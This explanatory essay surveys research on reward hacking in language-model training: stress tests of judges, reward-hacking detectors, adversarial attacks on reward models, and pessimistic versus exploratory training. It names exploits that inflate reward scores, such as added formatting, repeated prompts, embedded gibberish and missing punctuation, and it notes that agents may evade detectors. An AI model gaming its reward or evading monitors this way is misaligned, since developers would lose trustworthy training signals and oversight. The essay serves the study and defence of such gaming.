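Answer checkers also have a reference answer, which uncertainty penalties lack. It can separate an excellent answer from an exploit with the same score, which no method could do in the two-worlds argument about best-of-N sampling. A checker can therefore sometimes reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. But the reference answer doesn't reveal the errors that the checker still makes. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved that a checker's verdicts alone can't guarantee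 fewer accepted errors without losing right answers, but that also auditing accepted answers can make this possible.

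## Testing the judge and collecting new labels

Open-ended tasks such as summarizing or giving advice have no reference answers, but designers can still investigate doubtful answers instead of only lowering their rewards. They can test which features of an answer affect a reward model's score, search for answers it scores too highly, or ask people to judge answers whose scores are uncertain.

### Changing only the form or only the content

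A stress test edits an answer in a controlled way and checks how a judge's score changes. The judge may be a reward model or a language model that grades answers. *Judge Reliability Harness*, an open-source library, generates edits that keep the answer's meaning and edits that change it. The score should stay about the same for the first kind and move for the second.

Suppose a reward model gives a plain summary a score of 5.0. Adding headings and bold type raises the score to 6.2, while correcting a wrong date raises it only to 5.3, so formatting affects this reward model four times as much as that correction. After training, the policy's summaries score 6.5 on average, up from 5.0. When the designer strips out the formatting, the average falls to 5.4. Unlike an uncertainty penalty, this test can divide the 1.5-point gain into 1.1 points from formatting and 0.4 points that may be genuine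 improvement.

The test can also misclassify improvement as gaming. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, so removing them makes the recipe worse, but the test would count their effect on the score as gaming. The designer therefore has to decide beforehand which features should matter, just as a school needs causal knowledge to choose what to reward.

Making an answer worse in a controlled way is easier than making it better. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) used 2,400 altered answers in 22 categories to test whether language models detect drops in factual accuracy, instruction following, coherence in long texts, and reasoning. But a judge that detects every added error may still fail to identify an answer that is better than anything in its training data. Testing for that would require answers that experts had improved.

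### How often an alarm is false

Designers can also monitor the policy itself for signs of gaming. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) did this in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* for agents trained in 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. Experts labeled 2,156 episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3% of them. Six statistical detectors together caught 81.7% of the hacking, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct.

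These figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 6%. If 213 of every 1,000 episodes involve hacking, the detectors catch 174 of them and raise about 222 alarms in total, so they wrongly flag about 48 of the 787 honest episodes.

That 6% false-alarm rate is an average over all honest episodes, and the rate could be much higher for unusually good ones. One detector flags scores far above the normal range, and another flags unusual sequences of actions. An agent that discovered a better strategy could trigger both, although the final decision also depends on the other detectors. Shihab and colleagues don't report a separate false-alarm rate for genuine improvements.

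They estimate that a stricter alarm threshold would make 85% to 90% of alarms correct but catch only 65% to 70% of the hacking. Two of the detectors also compare the proxy reward with the true objective, which a designer can measure in a game but usually not in a conversation.

Shihab and colleagues then tested several ways to reduce hacking. They count only the agent's legitimate performance as performance that a method should preserve, so the last column roughly measures lost quality.

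| Method | Reduction in hacking | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral constraints | 28.1% | 5.7% |
| Rebalanced rewards | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| Several objectives in the reward | 41.3% | 6.8% |
| Adversarial training | 47.8% | 8.4% |
| Combination | 54.6% | 9.1% |

Rebalancing the rewards stopped more hacking than constraining behavior did and reduced performance less. In the other comparisons, methods that stopped more hacking also reduced performance more. The researchers expect worse tradeoffs outside controlled experiments, partly because agents may learn to evade the detectors.

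### Searching for answers that fool a reward model

Stress tests find only the flaws that someone thought to test for. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model, the attacker, to search for flaws automatically. The attacker writes answers that one reward model (the target) scores highly and another (the comparison model) scores very low. If the target's score is above its average for the starting model's answers to the same prompt, the attacker earns

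target score − λ × comparison score

Otherwise, it earns much less. The researchers scaled both models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and tried values of λ from 8 to 12.

The large λ steers the attacker toward bad answers rather than any answers on which the models disagree. Suppose answer A scores 6 from the target and 1 from the comparison model, while answer B scores 1 and −3. With λ = 1, the attacker gets 5 for A and 4 for B, so the higher reward goes to an answer that both models score above zero. With λ = 10, it gets −4 for A and 31 for B.

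Bukharin and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model. They counted an attack as a strict success if the target model scored the answer above average but the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The full method succeeded 93% of the time. A version without the extra weight on the comparison model succeeded 16% of the time, so disagreement alone did not reliably identify bad answers.

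The researchers also measured the correlation between disagreement and answer quality, using the gold score. It was −0.05 among the starting model's ordinary answers and −0.70 among the attacker's. They conclude that penalizing disagreement throughout training may mostly add noise, although large disagreements can help find bad answers. The stronger correlation may partly reflect the search itself, since the attacker was looking for answers that the comparison model scored low.

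They then attacked three leading reward models and found a different flaw in each. The table shows how often people and two language models agreed that the attacker's answer was worse than the answer paired with it. People judged 50 pairs for each reward model.

| Target | Example of what it overrated | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
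| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Gibberish inside a long answer | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | Missing punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The 24% figure may be low because the attacks also fooled Llama 405B. Bukharin and colleagues warn that language model judges can underestimate an attack's success for this reason.

### When a presumed bad answer is good

To repair the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues keep the attacker's answers that the target scores above average and on which the models disagree unusually strongly. They pair each with an answer from the starting model that the target also scores above average, and label the attacker's answer as worse. They then add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch.

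The method assumes an answer is bad if the comparison model scores it very low, and nobody checks these labels. The human judgments suggest that this assumption is usually right, but for two of the three reward models, about a fifth of the attacker's answers were not clearly worse than their counterparts. Some of these may have been equally good rather than better.

A wrong label could do lasting harm. If the comparison model misjudges an answer that solves a problem by an unusual but valid method, the answer enters the training data as a bad example, and the new reward model may learn to mark down other answers that use the method. Adversarial training makes the error part of the reward model, whereas an uncertainty penalty leaves the underlying reward model unchanged, so the designer can recover such answers by reducing λ.

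After adversarial training, the reward model's overall accuracy on RewardBench's ordinary pairs of answers rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. Accuracy improved on reasoning and difficult chat questions but fell from 97.2% to 96.1% on easier chat questions. The benchmark doesn't show how the new reward model treats excellent answers that differ from those in its training data.

The main benefit was more stable training. With real preference data, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the simulated test, the best gold reward was only slightly higher, so a designer who could stop ordinary training at its peak would get most of the same quality. The method also tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

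Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks were too similar, so the reward model overfitted to them. Mislabeled good answers might also have contributed, but the experiments don't test this.

After two rounds of retraining, the attacks stopped working. But the attacker can't find an exploit that both reward models overrate, so errors that every model shares can survive, as they do in ensembles. The researchers rejected an earlier proposal to have people look for such errors because it was too expensive. However, 1,000 answers are few enough for people to check, and checking them would catch most of the wrong labels before they entered the training data.

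### Contrasts with known labels

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) builds pairs of answers so that the correct label is known in advance. A language model rewrites an answer to worsen one attribute that should matter, such as accuracy. The reward model then learns to prefer the original.

The rewriting may also change the answer's length or tone, so the reward model could learn to prefer the original's style instead of its accuracy. To prevent this, a language model restores the worsened attribute while keeping the new style. The restored version should be as good as the original, so the reward model trains on the two as a tie. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a tie means each answer would win half the time, so the training error is smallest when their scores are equal.

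Another kind of tie pairs two answers with an unrelated question. Neither answers the question, so the reward model should not prefer one for its style.

These ties can correct an error that every reward model shares. For example, if all the models prefer long summaries, a tie between a long summary and an equally good short one is evidence against that preference.

The labels are only as reliable as the rewriting. If the language model doesn't fully restore the accuracy, training on the tie teaches the reward model to ignore a real difference in quality. The same thing happens if the tied answers differ in a valuable quality that the designer forgot to list. Training on the tie then doesn't teach the reward model to penalize that quality, but a policy gets no reward for improving it.

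### Why a cautious policy leaves its doubts unresolved

Designers can also pause training, ask people to compare new answers, and update the reward model. The new answers usually come from the current policy, so the policy influences what the reward model learns next. A pessimistic policy seldom writes the answers whose labels would most improve the reward model.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, PEPO, that illustrates this effect. PEPO builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It divides the comparisons into subsets and trains one policy on each. It then weights every answer by the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it, with a correction that puts the policies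 on a common scale.

Suppose three policies give an ordinary answer probabilities of 40%, 45% and 50%, and an unusual answer 30%, 20% and 0.1%. Ignoring the correction, the combined policy uses the lowest probability for each answer, so it writes the ordinary answer 400 times as often as the unusual one. If it used the average, the ratio would be only about 2.7. A single policy that gives an answer a very low probability is therefore enough to almost eliminate that answer from the next batch of labels.

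This caution makes sense if no more data will arrive. Barla and colleagues argue that when one answer has a slightly higher estimated reward than another but much greater uncertainty, it is more reasonable to choose the more certain answer. They prove that PEPO can compete with any policy that the existing comparisons cover well. The guarantee doesn't extend to improvements outside those comparisons, and the cautious policy does little to collect data on them.

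Exploration methods favor answers whose reward is uncertain, often by adding a multiple of the uncertainty to the reward instead of subtracting it. They do this to learn whether those answers are good. The policy can then keep using the good ones, while the new labels lower the estimated reward of the rest.

Suppose an ordinary answer is worth 1.0 for certain, and the starting model writes it 99% of the time. An unusual answer makes up the other 1% and has an estimated value of 1.2. Its uncertainty u is 0.5/√m after m labels, and it has one label so far, so u is 0.5. The KL penalty has a weight of 0.1. Six more labels would reduce u to 0.19, which is enough to show whether the unusual answer is better or worse than the ordinary one if its true value is 1.2 or 0.8.

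| Source of the new answers | Share that are unusual | Answers needed to get six more labels |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on r − u | 0.05% | About 12,000 |
| Starting model | 1% | 600 |
| Policy trained on r | 6.9% | About 86 |
| Policy trained on r + u | 92% | About 7 |

The pessimistic policy writes the unusual answer one-twentieth as often as the starting model. If the answer is really worth 1.2, this policy loses 0.2 on almost every response as long as the answer is unlabeled. If the answer is worth only 0.8, the exploring policy loses 0.2 on about six responses and then stops giving that answer.

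### What exploration and new labels can get wrong

Exploration looks this good partly because the example has only one uncertain answer. A language model can write an enormous number of strange answers, most of them useless. Bukharin and colleagues' attacker searched for disagreement as well as high scores from the target, and its results included gibberish and repeated prompts. A policy rewarded for uncertainty could fill the labeling budget with similar answers. Exploration therefore needs some independent sign of quality to decide which uncertain answers a person should label.

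Users could also receive bad answers while the policy explores. A designer can avoid this by using an exploring policy to write answers for labelers and a cautious one to serve users. Separating the two is harder for agents whose actions have real effects, because a person may not be able to judge an action without seeing its consequences.

PEPO offers another way to choose what to label. It writes an answer by repeatedly sampling from one of its policies and rejecting some of the results. This takes more attempts when the policies don't agree on a likely answer, so a designer could record the prompts that needed many attempts and have people compare the rejected answers. Barla and colleagues don't test this use, but it would let the designer investigate doubtful answers without showing them to users.

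More labels help only if the labelers can recognize true quality. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can develop the same blind spots when designers train them in turn. If labelers prefer a confident tone even when the facts are wrong, more comparisons will lower the reward model's uncertainty u without correcting its error, so an uncertainty penalty will give even less protection against confident, false answers.

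An exploring policy would find such an error sooner, but labelers would then approve it. New labels can separate exploits from improvements only when they are based on better evidence, such as the findings of an expert who had time to check the facts. This may partly explain why repeatedly retraining a reward model brings diminishing returns.

### Correct rankings that teach slowly

A conservative reward can slow improvement even when it ranks the better answer first. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (2025) proves that if the reward varies little across the starting policy's answers, both the proxy reward and the true reward rise slowly during reinforcement learning, because the policy receives only a weak signal about which way to change.

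In the earlier numerical example, an uncertainty penalty with λ = 1.2 still ranked the better, unfamiliar answer g above the ordinary answer o, but it cut g's advantage from 0.8 to 0.2. In a simple policy-gradient method with only these two answers and no KL penalty, training would take four times as long to raise the probability of g by a given amount.

The slowdown doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, which depends only on the order of the scores. But a reinforcement learning run with a fixed number of steps could end before the model has improved as much as it could. GRPO would cancel the slowdown in this two-answer example because it divides rewards by their standard deviation.

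This loss differs from putting g below o, and accuracy tests such as RewardBench don't detect it because they measure how often the better answer scores higher, but not how much higher. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* concludes that a more accurate reward model isn't necessarily a better one to train with.

Low reward variance slows both gaming and improvement, so it doesn't separate them. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so one policy may learn quickly from a reward model while another learns slowly from the same one. A reward model that easily distinguishes a weak policy's good answers from its bad ones may give a stronger policy's answers nearly identical scores. New comparisons between the stronger policy's answers could restore some of the missing differences in score, if people can tell which answer is better.

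### Does cautious initial training increase gaming?

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) suggest that conservative training can make later gaming worse. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter language model with DPO, using different values of β, the setting that controls how close the policy stays to its starting point. They then trained each version further with reinforcement learning, using the average score of three smaller reward models as the reward. They used accuracy on GSM8K as the true reward.

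The researchers measure gaming with the gap

proxy score now/|proxy score at the start| − true score now/|true score at the start|

They then add up the gap over the training run, counting only the periods when it is positive.

| Caution in initial training (β) | Cumulative gap | Average disagreement of the reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

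Sahoo and colleagues argue that cautious training makes a policy's answers less varied, that the reward models disagree more about these answers, and that later training exploits the disagreement. The experiment provides little evidence for this explanation, though it is plausible, since a policy with few kinds of answer has fewer ways to find genuine improvements.

Sahoo and colleagues report a statistically significant relationship (p < 0.05) between β and the cumulative gap, but they tested only three settings, which is too few to establish one. Three unrelated values would fall in increasing order one time in six, so a perfect ordering can't give a p-value below about 0.17. If a perfect ordering in either direction counts, the minimum is 0.33. They also fitted a curve with three adjustable parameters to the three points. They acknowledge that the fit is exact by construction, so the "optimal"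 β of about 1.08 they derive from it has little support.

The paper's measurements don't fit the proposed explanation well. Entropy, which measures the variety of a policy's possible next words, started between 0.81 and 0.82 in all three versions. During reinforcement learning, the most cautious version's entropy rose slightly instead of falling. That version's answers were also closer to the reward models' training data than the others', although the paper's conclusion is that answers outside that data are to blame. Disagreement did rise with β, but only by 3% between the two highest settings, while the cumulative gap more than tripled.

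The gap is hard to interpret. It was negative for most of the training. By Sahoo and colleagues' formula, this means that the proxy score, relative to its starting size, was lower than the true score, but they read it as the proxy overestimating true performance. The cumulative measure discards these negative periods, so it describes only a small part of the training.

Dividing by the starting proxy score is also a problem, because a starting score near zero inflates the gap. A rise in the proxy from 1.0 to 1.5 adds 0.5 to the gap, but the same rise from 0.01 to 0.51 adds 50. The arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores could therefore change the gap enormously. This might explain why the gap in the least cautious run swung to about −3 million. Different starting scores might also explain some of the difference between 31.1 and 145.8.

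Sahoo and colleagues offer a proof that entropy never rises as β increases, but their derivation leads to the opposite result, that it never falls. The derivation also omits a term that is constant only if the starting model gives every answer the same probability. Otherwise, entropy can rise or fall as β increases. For example, if the starting model gives two answers probabilities of 99% and 1%, less cautious training that favors the rare answer can increase entropy by making the two equally likely.

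The experiment also changed two things at once, because the penalty for moving away from the initial policy during reinforcement learning was proportional to β too. The most cautious version therefore had the heaviest penalty setting in that later stage, and the results can't show which stage, if either, caused the difference.

The claim that cautious initial training amplifies gaming is therefore still a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by using more values of β, repeating each run several times, and keeping the later penalty constant. They should also compare the runs' accuracy on GSM8K directly, because a cautious policy's slow gains in accuracy are a different problem from accuracy lost by gaming the reward.
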